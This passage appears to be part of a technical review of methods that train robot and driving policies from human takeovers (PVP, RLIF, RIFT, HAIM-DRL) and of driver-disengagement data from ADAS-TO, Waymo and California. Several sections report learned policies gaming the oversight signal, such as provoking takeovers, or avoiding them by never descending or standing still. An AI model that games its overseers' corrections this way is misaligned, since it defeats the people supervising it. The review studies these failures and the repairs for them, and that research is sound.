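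*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the penalty of 1 for a takeover and adds a reward of 10 for success. Operators may react differently to the same behaviour, so the method learns a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of one average, and prefers actions whose worst outcomes are least bad. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report 22% higher success than RLIF. RLIF did poorly at inserting a USB plug, and they suggest this was probably because the operator's view was partly blocked and takeovers came late or at the wrong moment.

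### Proxy value propagation

In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) return to using the operator's actions as examples, but also mark the actions the policy would have taken instead as bad. The policy keeps proposing actions while the operator is in control, so the log has two actions for each of those steps, the operator's action a_H and the policy's proposed action a_R.

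PVP trains Q, where higher is now better, to give the first a value of +1 and the second a value of −1. The loss for these steps is

(Q(s, a_H) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_R) + 1)²

A second loss covers all steps, including uncorrected ones:

(Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))²

Here s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. This is the standard update in reinforcement learning with the reward left out. It makes the value of each step depend on the value of the next, so the +1 and −1 labels can affect the values of steps that have no label. As in IWR, half of each training batch comes from human-controlled steps.

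Peng and colleagues explain why they set values directly instead of using rewards of +1 and −1. During a takeover, the robot doesn't carry out the action it proposed, so the situation that would have followed is unknown and reinforcement learning can't use the −1. In a preliminary experiment with only the remaining +1 for human control, the policy learned to misbehave constantly because that made the human take over.

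In the shelf episode, PVP assigns its negative labels to the actions the policy proposed between 24.0 and 30.0 seconds. The bad grip at 20.0 seconds has no label, so its value comes only from the steps that follow. At 24.0 seconds the best available action is the operator's, with a value of +1. If the discount is 0.99 and Q fits both losses perfectly, the bad grip gets a value of at least 0.67, which is the same size as RLIF's penalty but with the opposite sign. Real networks don't fit perfectly, and early in training the policy still prefers its own actions, so negative values can spread backwards too. But the equations don't directly discourage a mistake that the operator corrects several seconds later.

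PVP nevertheless did well in driving simulators with human operators. In one, its policy reached the destination in 86% of test runs, compared with 47% for IWR and 5% for HG-DAgger, and it used less than half as many human steps as either. Without the second loss, success fell to 22%. In another simulator, success fell from 73% to 33% when Peng and colleagues discarded the uncorrected robot steps. PVP therefore seems to rely heavily on these steps, even though it gives them no label. The researchers ran the competing human-supervised methods fewer times than PVP and reported the best saved policy from each run, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

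Peng and colleagues also prove that the discounted total of unwanted behaviour during training is at most (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ), where κ is the rate at which the operator misses bad actions, ε is the operator's own error rate, ψ is the share of time under human control and γ is the discount factor. The bound applies to the robot and its supervisor together and doesn't limit what the policy will do alone.

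Two later papers on driving build on this work or compare their methods with it. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) applies the same labels to distributions of values. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) reports higher success and fewer safety violations than PVP after 10,000 training steps.

### Proxy values on mobile robots

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* takes PVP out of simulation under the name PVP4Real. It keeps both losses for Q and adds behavioural cloning to the policy's loss, which becomes

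−Q(s, π(s)) − log π(a_H | s)

The first term favours actions with high values. The second applies only to human-controlled steps and favours the operator's action.

The researchers trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch. In one task, the delivery robot had to drive down a corridor using only colour and depth images. In the other, each robot had to follow a person from about four metres away, using a bounding box around the person in the camera image. Training took 2,000 steps at five per second, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including computing time.

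They compared PVP4Real with behavioural cloning on about 2,000 steps of human demonstration, with 20 trials for each test:

| Test | PVP4Real | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: moving straight | 100% | 25% |
| Corridor: avoiding fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Corridor: avoiding a walking person | 90% | 45% |
| Corridor: emergency stop | 100% | 60% |
| Following, delivery robot: sudden stop | 85% | 45% |
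| Following, four-legged robot: sharp turn | 100% | 0% |

The person being followed never made the sharp turn during training. The cloned policy lost sight of the person and turned the wrong way, probably because the demonstrations contained few moments when the person was nearly out of view.

These results show that takeovers can train a real robot very quickly. They are weaker evidence about which part of the method is responsible, because the tests on physical robots compared it only with cloning. HG-DAgger, which also collects corrections in the situations where the robot gets into trouble, might have come much closer to PVP4Real's results than cloning did. In simulation, PVP4Real completed the task more often than EIL with less expert help, and needed fewer interventions than PVP. The expert in those simulations was another trained policy, which took over by a fixed rule.

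### What each method takes silence to mean

The methods treat the shelf episode as follows:

| Part of the episode | EIL | RLIF | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal restocking, 0 to 20.0 s | Good enough | Reward 0 | No label |
| Bad grip, 20.0 to 20.5 s | Good enough | Reward 0 | No label |
| Carton slips, 20.5 to 22.5 s | Good enough | Reward 0 | No label |
| Carton slips, 22.5 to 24.0 s | Bad | Reward −1 on the last step, 0 before it | No label |
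| Operator corrects, 24.0 to 30.0 s | Operator's action scores best | Reward 0 | +1 for the operator's action, −1 for the policy's |
| Robot carries on, 30.0 to 60.0 s | Good enough | Reward 0 | No label |

EIL labels each step where the human doesn't intervene as acceptable, except for steps in the window before a takeover. The label means only that the action was acceptable, not that it was the best one, and what happens four seconds later doesn't change it.

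RLIF values a step without a takeover according to what happens afterward. If takeovers often follow, the step gets a low value. If none ever follows, its value is 0, the highest possible under this reward. RLIF therefore treats a completely uncorrected run as perfect, a stronger conclusion than EIL's "good enough". If the operator had failed to notice the slipping carton, EIL would have learned that the grip was acceptable, while RLIF would have learned that no grip could be better.

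Peng and colleagues also interpret the absence of a correction as agreement with the robot, but their loss doesn't encode this directly. PVP uses an uncorrected step mainly to learn which situation follows which action, and the step's value depends on the labels that spread to it. The mobile-robot paper presents this as an advantage over EIL, which it describes as imitating uncorrected actions after someone has carefully tuned the window. The point about tuning is fair, but EIL only keeps the cost of those actions below a threshold and doesn't imitate them.

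*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) compares steps with each other instead of giving them fixed labels. One version assumes that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse until the takeover, so each step should have a higher value than the next. Another assumes that the behaviour improves up to a peak and then gets worse. The method estimates the time of the peak while it learns the values. In the shelf episode, the ideal estimate would be 20.0 seconds, just before the bad grip. The method searches for the peak only within a limited period before the takeover, so engineers still have to choose how far back to look.

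Wang tested these ideas on 876 corrections from 120 people. Comparing the steps before the takeover with each other helped predict when people would intervene, while comparing the correction with the robot's original plan was better for inferring what they wanted the robot to do. Combining the two worked well for both tasks, including for people whose data the method had not seen. The tests measured predictions about people, and Wang did not use the learned values to train a robot.

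## Does avoiding takeovers amount to doing the task well?

RLIF gives a run without takeovers the highest possible value, so it relies on the assumption that avoiding takeovers amounts to doing the task well. That assumption can fail even when the operator is perfectly attentive and reacts at once, because the operator still has to decide which behaviour justifies a takeover. Many operators step in only for certain kinds of failure, such as safety violations, and tolerate behaviour that is safe but poor.

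*Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), the first version of *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, analyses this problem for operators who have only a stop button. It describes three robots trying to reach a goal. One is about to hit a wall, one is following a wrong but harmless path, and one is stuck. All three are doing badly, but an operator might stop only one or two of them.

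### The behaviours that draw the fewest takeovers

Let μ(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy spends in situation s taking action a, with later steps counting slightly less because of the discount. Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the operator takes over at that point. The policy's takeover rate is then

I = Σ μ(s, a) · φ(s, a)

where the sum runs over every pair of situation and action. If there are finitely many pairs, the values of μ that policies can produce form a solid with flat sides. The takeover rate is linear in μ, so its lowest value always falls on a corner, an edge or a whole side of this solid. All the behaviours there draw equally few takeovers, and a method that only counts takeovers has no reason to prefer one of them to another.

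In a simplified version of the shelf task, the robot either grips each carton firmly and shelves it, grips it loosely and drops it, or stands still. The possible mixtures of these three behaviours form a triangle. If the operator stops only loose grips, the takeover rate is the share of loose grips, and takeovers are lowest along the edge between always shelving and always standing still. If the operator also stops the robot for standing still, takeovers are lowest only at the corner where the robot shelves every carton.

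An intervention rule is informative to the extent that avoiding takeovers narrows the robot's behaviour towards what the operator wants. Suppose the desired behaviour never leads to a takeover. If every departure from it risks a takeover, immediately or later, whatever the robot does next, then the desired behaviour is the only one that avoids all risk of a takeover. If the robot can depart from it and continue without that risk, other behaviours avoid takeovers too, and some of them may be useless.

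In most of their experiments, Pronovost and colleagues use an operator with a fixed threshold B, who takes over when

Q\*(s, π\*(s)) − Q\*(s, a) > B

Here π\* is the best policy and Q\* is its value function, so the left side is how much value the robot's action loses compared with the best action. A strict operator has a small B. As B grows, the set of behaviours that draw no takeovers can only grow, because a tolerant operator allows everything that a strict one allows. Luo and colleagues prove the same nesting for RLIF in their appendix, although the lemma is worded as if the set shrinks. Tolerated losses also add up. If B is 1, a policy can lose almost one point of value at every step without a takeover, and a run may last hundreds of steps.

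Even when only a few behaviors avoid takeovers, they can be the wrong ones. If an operator stops the shelf robot whenever it touches a carton, the robot can avoid takeovers only by standing still.

### A lander that stays off the ground

Pronovost and colleagues tested simple, explicit rules in Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a small craft must land on a landing area. They plotted the runs of an expert policy and looked for conditions that it never entered, such as certain vertical speeds. The simulated operator stopped the craft whenever it entered one of those conditions. The team tried three such rules, separately and in combination.

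Policies trained with RLIF's objective learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground. A craft that never descends gets a perfect score under a rule against descending too fast. The policies also varied a lot between training runs, as one would expect when many different behaviours share the best score.

In this case the operator watched constantly, reacted at once and stopped the craft only with good cause. The takeovers were correct, but it was a mistake to infer from a lack of takeovers that the craft was doing its job.

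### RIFT: keeping close to the old policy

The repair that Pronovost and colleagues propose, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), keeps the new policy close to the old one, which serves as a second source of information about the task. The old policy may come from demonstrations, simulation or hand-written rules. If π₀ is the old policy, RIFT looks for the policy π that maximises

E Σ γᵗ [ −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · D(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)) ]

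The first term is RLIF's penalty for takeovers. In the second, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The coefficient ω sets how strongly the objective keeps the new policy close to the old one, and setting it to zero gives RLIF's objective. For any other value, the solution is the policy closest to the old one among those that draw no more takeovers than the solution does.

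For a single decision, the solution has a simple form:

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(−φ(a) / ω)

Suppose the old shelf policy grips firmly 60% of the time, grips loosely 30% and stands still 10%, and the operator stops only loose grips. With a small ω, the new policy almost never grips loosely, and the other two actions keep their ratio of six to one, so it grips firmly about 86% of the time and stands still about 14%. RLIF's objective gives this policy the same score as one that never moves.

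A drawback in this example is that the robot now stands still more often than before, because the old policy did so and the operator tolerates it. RIFT can remove the faults that lead to takeovers, but it relies on the old policy for everything else. Similarly, in the lander task, RIFT usually reached the landing area, but under rules about horizontal motion its failures were crashes into the ground, which those rules don't cover.

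Pronovost and colleagues found the divergence unstable with their software's usual action distributions, so they replaced the old policy's distribution with a narrow bell curve around its chosen action. In their usual setting, the penalty for departing from the old policy is then 0.2 times the squared distance between the old and new actions. On a control that runs from −1 to 1, a change of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.05 per step, compared with 1 for a takeover.

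The other detail is that when an emergency stop ends a run, RIFT computes the value of the last step as if the run had continued. It adds γV(s′), the estimated value of the next situation, to the penalty. Treating the stop as final would cut off all later rewards, and that loss can outweigh every other term in the objective. Policies trained that way learned to avoid stops above all else, even with the takeover penalty set to zero, and their success rate collapsed.

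### When the update is guaranteed to help

Let Ψ(π) be the average divergence of a policy π from the desired policy π\*, measured over the situations that π\* visits. Two results that Pronovost and colleagues prove combine into an exact equation for what one RIFT update does to this distance:

Ψ(new) = Ψ(old) − K − (I_new − I\*) / ω

Here K is the average divergence of the new policy from the old one over the situations the new policy visits. I_new and I\* are the takeover rates of the new policy and the desired policy.

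K is never negative, so if the desired policy would draw no more takeovers than the new one, the update brings the robot at least K closer to the desired policy. This condition always holds when the desired policy is among the behaviours with the fewest takeovers, however many others tie with it. In the shelf example, where both takeover rates are practically zero, Ψ falls from 0.51 to 0.15, and K accounts for the whole difference of 0.36.

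The update can therefore help even when the operator isn't very informative, as long as the operator doesn't object to the desired behaviour much more than to what the robot ends up doing. An operator who stops the robot whenever it is about to finish breaks this condition, and the update can then make the policy worse. Pronovost and colleagues also expect random takeovers to bring no improvement on average.

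They show that, when penalties are small, a takeover is useful because it reduces Ψ if it penalises an action the robot takes in that situation more often than the desired policy would. If the operator can't see individual actions and reacts only to situations, a stop helps when the robot gets into that situation more often than the desired policy would.

The guarantee also requires that the old policy give every action some probability, that the operator's rule stay fixed while the robot collects data, and that training find the best policy for the objective. Even then, a smaller Ψ doesn't guarantee more successful runs. Ψ covers only the situations that the desired policy visits, so small errors can still compound, as they do in behavioural cloning.

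### Tests across thresholds

The main lander tests started with an old policy, cloned from demonstrations, that succeeded about half the time. Pronovost and colleagues set B to 5, 3 and 1 for rules with low, medium and high informativeness. They chose these values by how well RLIF's objective performed with each, so in practice they measured informativeness by how much of the task a policy can learn from takeovers alone.

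RIFT had a higher success rate than RLIF at every threshold, and its advantage was largest where the takeovers were least informative. RLIF needed highly informative takeovers to succeed, because training without a penalty for departing from the old policy erased what that policy had learned.

They found the same pattern with two simulated figures, one walking and one running. With the running figure, RIFT earned more reward than either the old policy or RLIF, but takeovers remained fairly common, partly because one takeover at any point in a long trial was enough to mark the whole trial as having one.

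The best ω was larger when takeovers were less informative, as the theory suggests. The exact value was not critical, since performance stayed close to the best over a 10- to 100-fold range of ω.

All of the operators in these tests were simulated. The threshold operator was an optimal policy that applied an exact rule equally strictly in every situation. A person might be very strict near a wall and relaxed elsewhere, and thresholds also differ between people. Simulation also makes it easy to overlook how much time a person would spend supervising. The lander trained for 2.5 million steps, which would take about 69 hours to watch at the shelf robot's 10 decisions per second. The comparison with RLIF is also limited, because Luo and colleagues' experiments also trained on the operator's corrective steps, which an emergency stop doesn't supply.

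### False and missing takeovers

Pronovost and colleagues also made the simulated operator unreliable. In one series of tests, the operator sometimes stopped the robot for no reason, and in the other, the operator sometimes failed to stop it when the rule required it. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Probability of error | False takeovers: RLIF | False takeovers: RIFT | Missing takeovers: RLIF | Missing takeovers: RIFT |
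|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 99 | 66 | 99 |
| 0.4 | 58 | 97 | 58 | 99 |
| 0.8 | 47 | 92 | 31 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 67 | 91 | 45 | 99 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 85 | 53 | 97 |
| 0.99 | 59 | 61 | 20 | 95 |

In the false-takeover series, the probability is the chance that an otherwise faultless run of typical length has at least one false takeover, while in the missing-takeover series it is the chance of a miss at each step where the operator should have stepped in. In a 600-step run like the shelf episode, a false-takeover probability of 0.9 corresponds to a chance of about 0.4% per step.

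RIFT was barely affected by missing takeovers. If the operator misses 99% of bad steps at random, the average penalty per bad step falls from 1 to 0.01. The same behaviours still lead to no takeovers, and the lower penalty has the same effect on the objective as making ω 100 times larger, which is about as much variation in ω as RIFT tolerated in the earlier tests. This depends on the misses being random. If an operator always overlooks the same fault, its penalty is zero, and the robot can repeat it indefinitely without a takeover.

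False takeovers did more damage because each one ends the run, so the robot sees less of the later parts of the task. At the highest rate, RIFT lost its advantage. The RLIF figures rise and fall irregularly and vary by around 20 points either way between training runs, so small differences between them mean little.

Pronovost and colleagues also tested an operator who consistently objected to good behaviour. They shifted the lander's vertical-speed rule so that some or all of the expert's own descent speeds triggered takeovers, which meant the guarantee no longer applied. RIFT still learned to land, while RLIF's policies again avoided the ground. RIFT descended more slowly than the expert or the old policy, and sometimes circled back to try again after a failed landing.

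### Old policies that add nothing

RIFT helps only if the old policy contains information that the takeovers don't. Pronovost and colleagues tested this by training the old policy from scratch on the takeover penalty alone. It succeeded about half the time, much like the cloned policy in the main tests, but starting from it gave RIFT no meaningful advantage over RLIF. Two policies with similar success rates can therefore be very different starting points. The cloned policy contained information from demonstrations about where to go, while the other had learned only how to avoid being stopped.

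RIFT did worse than RLIF when the old policy was random, because it kept the robot close to behaviour unrelated to the task. With a good old policy but a very large ω of 100, the robot's behaviour hardly changed and didn't improve.

### Policies that provoke takeovers

Some policies instead learn to seek takeovers, as in Peng and colleagues' preliminary experiment with a reward for human control. In *HAIM-DRL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) trained a driving policy in a simulator, with a human driver who could take over. Their method combines proxy values, like those in PVP, with a penalty for actions that trigger a takeover. The penalty depends on how much the car's action differs from the driver's. Without it, the policy learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, where the driver had to take over. That policy reached its destination in 2% of unsupervised test runs, compared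 with 85% for the full method. With a flat penalty of 1 per takeover, the car stayed at its starting point, again with 2% success. Huang and colleagues ran each of these ablations only once, with a single driver, but the gap in success rates is very large.

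## How many takeovers mark a real failure?

Sirius, EIL and RLIF all treat a takeover as evidence that the robot had just behaved badly. The best data for checking this assumption comes from driving, where researchers and regulators have counted thousands of takeovers and some researchers have asked drivers why they took over.

### Why people take over

| Reason | Example | Was the policy's behaviour bad? |
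|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger | The car isn't braking for a stopped queue | Yes |
| Precaution | The driver brakes for a cyclist the car had already detected | Probably not, or only briefly |
| Discomfort | The car takes a bend safely but faster than the driver likes | Only by this driver's standard |
| Route or personal preference | The driver wants a different exit | No |
| Planned end of use | The driver turns into their own street and parks | No |
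| System request | The software reaches a limit and asks for the driver | Depends on the cause |
| Accident of handling | The driver's foot brushes a pedal | No |

The log doesn't record the reason, so someone has to work it out afterwards. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, did this for a research van that drove 236 km in mixed traffic with open-source software. Safety drivers and remote operators took over 30 times. An expert reviewed the recordings and put each takeover into one of five categories:

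- Critical safety failure: an accident was highly probable without the takeover.
- Precautionary: the software misbehaved for a moment but would probably have recovered.
- Regulatory violation: the van was about to break a traffic rule, without immediate danger.
- Operational deadlock: the van had stopped safely but couldn't find a way to continue.
- False positive: the software stayed within safe and legal bounds throughout.

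Six of the 30 were false positives. In five, the van was approaching an object it had detected, and in the sixth, a stop line. The real number of precautionary takeovers is probably higher, since the expert's "precautionary" category also covers cases where the van would have handled the situation. The expert judged from recordings alone, without interviews with the drivers, and Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are subjective.

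Three of the 30 takeovers followed hardware failures, such as a lost connection between the software and the vehicle. Like the computer faults in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, these failures had nothing to do with the policy's decisions.

The share of takeovers that mark a failure also depends on how good the policy is. Suppose, as in the earlier RLIF example, that an operator takes over after 80% of bad grips and 5% of good ones. If half of 1,000 grips are bad, there are 400 takeovers after bad grips and 25 after good ones, so 94% of takeovers mark a failure. If the policy improves until only 20 grips in 1,000 are bad, and the operator's habits stay the same, there are 16 takeovers after bad grips and 49 after good ones, so the share drops to 25%. A method that labels every pre-takeover window as bad will therefore get a larger share of those labels wrong as the robot improves.

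### Takeovers in ordinary cars

*ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a public dataset of 15,659 takeovers by 327 drivers in cars from 22 brands. The cars had driver-assistance systems, which control speed, steering or both while the driver stays responsible. A device on the windscreen recorded video of the road and data from the car's internal network. In 63% of the clips, only the manufacturer's own system was active. In most of the others, the device also controlled the car's speed using openpilot, an open-source assistance program.

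The researchers counted a takeover whenever assistance had been on for at least one second and then stayed off for at least one second. Each clip includes the ten seconds before and after the takeover. This definition covers all disengagements, including those the system started. The driver's first action was braking in 39.6% of clips, steering in 25.3% and accelerating in 13.5%, while 7.9% began with several actions at once. The remaining 13.7% showed none of these actions and are attributed to the system in the dataset. A driver who switched assistance off with a button would presumably be in this group too.

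Wang and colleagues then used a series of rules to separate planned terminations from forced takeovers. The rules detect signs that the driver was carrying out a plan, such as a turn, a lane change or a stop at a traffic light. A clip that matches any of them counts as planned. All other clips count as forced by default, including takeovers with no recognisable reason.

Four experts checked 500 clips and agreed with the rule-based labels on 84%. Among the clips labeled forced by the rules, agreement was only 77.1%, so nearly a quarter of these takeovers looked planned to the experts. Most disagreements involved ambiguous cases, such as a lane change that could have been a reaction to traffic. Both the experts' labels and the rule-based labels were inferences about the driver's intention from video and vehicle data.

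To find dangerous cases, Wang and colleagues looked at the 5,543 clips in which the car was closing in on a vehicle ahead. They calculated two quantities at the moment of takeover:

- Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed.
- Time headway is the gap divided by the car's own speed.

A takeover counted as safety-critical if the time to collision was under 3 seconds or the headway was under 0.8 seconds. This gave 285 cases, or 1.8% of all clips and 5.1% of those in which the car was closing in on another vehicle. Most takeovers were undramatic. The median time to collision was 14.9 seconds, and the median distance from the lane centre was only 16 cm.

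### What the 285 cases can establish

This kind of screening measures how much room was left when the driver took over, assuming both vehicles would have kept their speed. It can't show that the other 98% of takeovers were unnecessary. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stopped queue that its software hasn't noticed, and the driver brakes when the queue is 100 metres away. Because the driver acted early, the time to collision and the headway are both 3.6 seconds, and the screen misses a takeover that prevented a serious crash.

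The screen also misses dangers that don't involve a vehicle ahead, such as a pedestrian at the roadside, crossing traffic, or a car drifting out of its lane. Wang and colleagues left out lateral measures because the risk of a given deviation depends heavily on the surroundings.

The 285 cases may not all be failures either. A car travelling 20 metres behind another at 100 km/h has a headway of 0.72 seconds, which counts as critical. But if it is closing in at only 1 metre per second, a collision is 20 seconds away. Perhaps another driver has just cut in and the assistance system is already slowing the car.

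A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, attributed 78% of the critical cases to traffic, such as slow vehicles ahead. In 59% of the critical cases, it found visible warning cues at least three seconds before the takeover. The traffic share is high partly because the screening admitted only cases with a vehicle ahead. The sample is also uneven, since ten drivers supplied 40% of all the clips.

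### Asking the drivers

In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm et al., 2024), seventeen Porsche employees commuted for a week in a test car whose assistance function controlled speed but not steering. The function kept to the speed limit, slowed down for bends and followed the vehicle ahead. After each intervention, drivers recorded a spoken note on what they had done, the situation, their reason, and what they had wanted the car to do.

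The drivers intervened 3,335 times in 92.8 hours, or about once every 1.7 minutes. The count includes changes to the set speed, so it is broader than a count of takeovers alone. The table gives each driver equal weight so that those who intervened most don't dominate the results.

| Reason | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% |
| Traffic situations the function wasn't designed for | 27.7% |
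| Wrong input from sensors or maps | 12.3% |
| Unintentional | 2.3% |
| Unknown | 2.3% |
| Other | 1.4% |

More than half of the interventions therefore corrected a function that was working as intended. The largest group of preferences, about a quarter of all interventions, concerned speed on straight roads. In about 85% of these, the driver made the car exceed the speed limit. A training method that used these interventions as failure labels would treat obeying the limit as a mistake.

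The traffic situations are harder to classify. Drivers mostly braked to give way or to stop at red lights, which the function couldn't do. These takeovers were necessary, but retraining the function's choice of speeds wouldn't remove the need for them, since it had no means of responding to a red light. About a tenth of this group weren't takeovers, because the driver was just switching the function back on after a long stop.

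Only the 12.3% of interventions with wrong input clearly indicate a malfunction within the function's intended use. Typical cases were a vehicle ahead that the sensors missed and a misread speed sign. By this count, about one intervention in eight marks a real failure, or two in five if the traffic situations are included.

These shares come from one speed-control function, used on familiar, mostly rural routes by people who already knew it well. A robotaxi with a professional safety driver would have a different mix of reasons, with fewer interventions for personal taste. But the study has an advantage over ADAS-TO because drivers gave most of the reasons themselves. The researchers filled in a missing explanation only when the vehicle data made the reason obvious.

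### Preferences as training data

A takeover for personal preference can still be a good label if the aim is to suit that driver. In the commuter study, drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied with the function, with a rank correlation of −0.60 between satisfaction and interventions per minute. The correlation was not significant for traffic situations that the function wasn't designed to handle, perhaps because drivers didn't expect it to cope with them.

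*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the function that learns from these corrections. It stores a speed profile for each stretch of a known route. When the driver presses a pedal, the algorithm extends the correction backwards in time by half its duration, up to three seconds, because people react late. It then averages the driver's speed with the function's own, because people tend to overreact, and smooths the result. It directly copies changes to the set speed.

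Forty-three people drove both versions along a 4.5 km rural road in a moving simulator. An intervention was in effect for 54.7% of the driving time with the standard function and 23.0% with the adaptive one. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Everyone drove the standard version first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The intervention measure also somewhat favours the adaptive version, because a higher set speed counts as an intervention if the driver has to enter it again on each drive, but not if the function remembers it.

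The test road contained no situations outside the function's design, so the researchers treated every intervention as a deliberate preference. Even on this road, some inputs were accidental, and the function learned from them too. The affected drivers found it difficult and irritating to undo what it had learned.

The result supports using takeovers to adapt a function to one person, but not pooling such takeovers to train a policy for a whole fleet. If they were pooled, a takeover by one driver who wanted to go faster would be treated as a failure label for everyone else's car too.

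### Replaying the drive without the takeover

A driver's explanation shows why they took over, but not whether the car would have coped. Driving data can't settle this directly, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the takeover. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) makes the general point that real driving records only one outcome per episode, not what would have happened under a different action.

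Counterfactual replay estimates the missing outcome in simulation. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the self-driving company Waymo does it:

1. The simulator starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, and runs the driving software on the recorded sensor data.
2. The simulated car drives on for a few seconds while all other road users move as they did in the recording.
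3. If the car's path overlaps with another road user's, a behaviour model replaces that person's recorded movement with a plausible attempt to brake or swerve.
4. The simulator checks whether the two would still touch.

Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, used simulation in this way in its first disengagement report to California. Fortune (2016) reported that drivers had taken control 69 times for what Google classed as safety reasons. In Google's simulations, 13 of these takeovers (about 19%) prevented contact with another object. Google's software would have been at fault in 10 of the 13, and another driver's recklessness would have caused the other three.

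Schwall and colleagues give a much lower figure for 2019, when Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators. In simulated replays, more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact. The replays produced 29 contacts, five of them severe enough to set off an airbag. However, they counted every time automated driving ended as a disengagement, and they say that only a tiny fraction of disengagements were related to safety. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure how much the software or the operators' judgement changed.

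A replay without contact also doesn't prove that the car behaved well. The car might have run a red light on an empty road or blocked a junction, and both would be failures in Seegert and colleagues' classification.

### How replay depends on simulated road users

Schwall and colleagues show why simulations need behaviour models with the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In a simple replay without the takeover, the car keeps slowing while the vehicle behind follows its recorded path and runs into it. A real driver would probably have slowed too.

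The answer then depends on the model of that driver. Waymo's models produced a single response to each situation, although real reaction times vary and a slightly slower driver can turn a near miss into a crash. In one replay, a car drove the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The researchers assumed its driver was too impaired or tired to react, so the simulation ended with that car hitting the stationary Waymo at 29 mph. If they had assumed an alert driver, the same takeover might have counted as precautionary.

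The order of the steps adds a bias because the behaviour models run only after an overlap. They can remove a predicted contact but can't add one that the second step missed. In the recording, other people were reacting to the operator. If a cyclist kept clear because the operator had braked, the replay keeps the cyclist clear even though the simulated car doesn't brake.

Waymo limits these problems by simulating only a few seconds, and Schwall and colleagues call the results informative but not definitive. Checking such predictions against the truth requires another simulator. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* does this by rerunning the same simulated world with the car taking a different action. The other vehicle follows a fixed script, so the comparison doesn't address how people would have reacted.

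### California's disengagement counts

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements annually, and people used the counts to compare the companies. For example, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog cited the 2025 reports as a bad sign for a planned robotaxi from Uber, Lucid and Nuro.

California's disengagement counts don't support comparisons between companies, mainly because of how the state defined a disengagement. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, as it stood in January 2025, required companies to report a disengagement if the technology had failed or if "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take over immediately. Someone had to judge what safety required, so two companies with identical software could report different numbers because one told its drivers to take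 over earlier or interpreted the rule more broadly. If companies made that judgment by replaying events in simulation, the numbers would also depend on their models of other road users.

Companies also test on different roads and drive very different distances. In the 2025 reports, Waymo recorded about 3.3 million miles and Nuro about 158,000. Seegert and colleagues cite research in which rates in the California data range from 0.0002 to 3 disengagements per mile, a 15,000-fold difference. Differences in software quality may explain some of that range, but we can't tell how much from the counts alone.

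California has now dropped these counts. In February 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published annual reports covering more than 9 million test miles (DMV, 2026). On 28 April, it adopted new regulations (Reuters, *California adopts new rules*, 2026). The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says it removed disengagement reporting because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. That is broader than the rule's own wording, which suggests that people could easily interpret the rule in different ways.

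Companies must now report system failures that prevent the software from reliably doing its part of the driving. When a test driver is present, a takeover counts only if it responds to such a failure. Under the December 2025 draft, companies testing driverless vehicles would report monthly and companies with deployment permits would report quarterly, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*.

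The new rule should remove many precautionary takeovers from the data, but applying it still requires judgement. In one of Seegert and colleagues' cases, the van began a left turn and detected an oncoming car too late because a bus had hidden it. The van's perception system worked as well as it could have, but its planning software could not account for hidden vehicles. Companies might disagree about whether that is a malfunction or a design limitation.

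### Sorting takeovers before training

Classifying takeovers by reason and training only on those that provide information about the policy fixes this fault. After the simulator study, Schwager and colleagues recommended two filters for real cars. The first is a classifier that separates voluntary interventions from those made necessary by the function's limits. The second collects data over several drives and learns only from corrections that a driver repeats in the same place, which would remove most accidental ones. This second filter suits a commuter's car better than a robot that rarely meets the same situation twice.

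*DRARL* (disengagement-reason-augmented reinforcement learning; Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates the filtering of disengagements for driving policies trained by reinforcement learning. It looks for the reason for each disengagement in the behaviour of other road users, on the theory that such policies tend to fail in situations unlike their training data.

A prediction model uses the policy's past driving to learn how other road users usually move. For each road user in a recorded takeover, it generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. If these give the actual position a probability below 0.01%, the software marks the movement as unfamiliar. It treats the first unfamiliar movement before the takeover as the start of the reason for it. If there is none, it classes the takeover as casual and discards it. Otherwise, it builds a simulated scene around the unfamiliar movement,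 combining recorded motion with reactive traffic models, and trains the policy on many variations of the scene.

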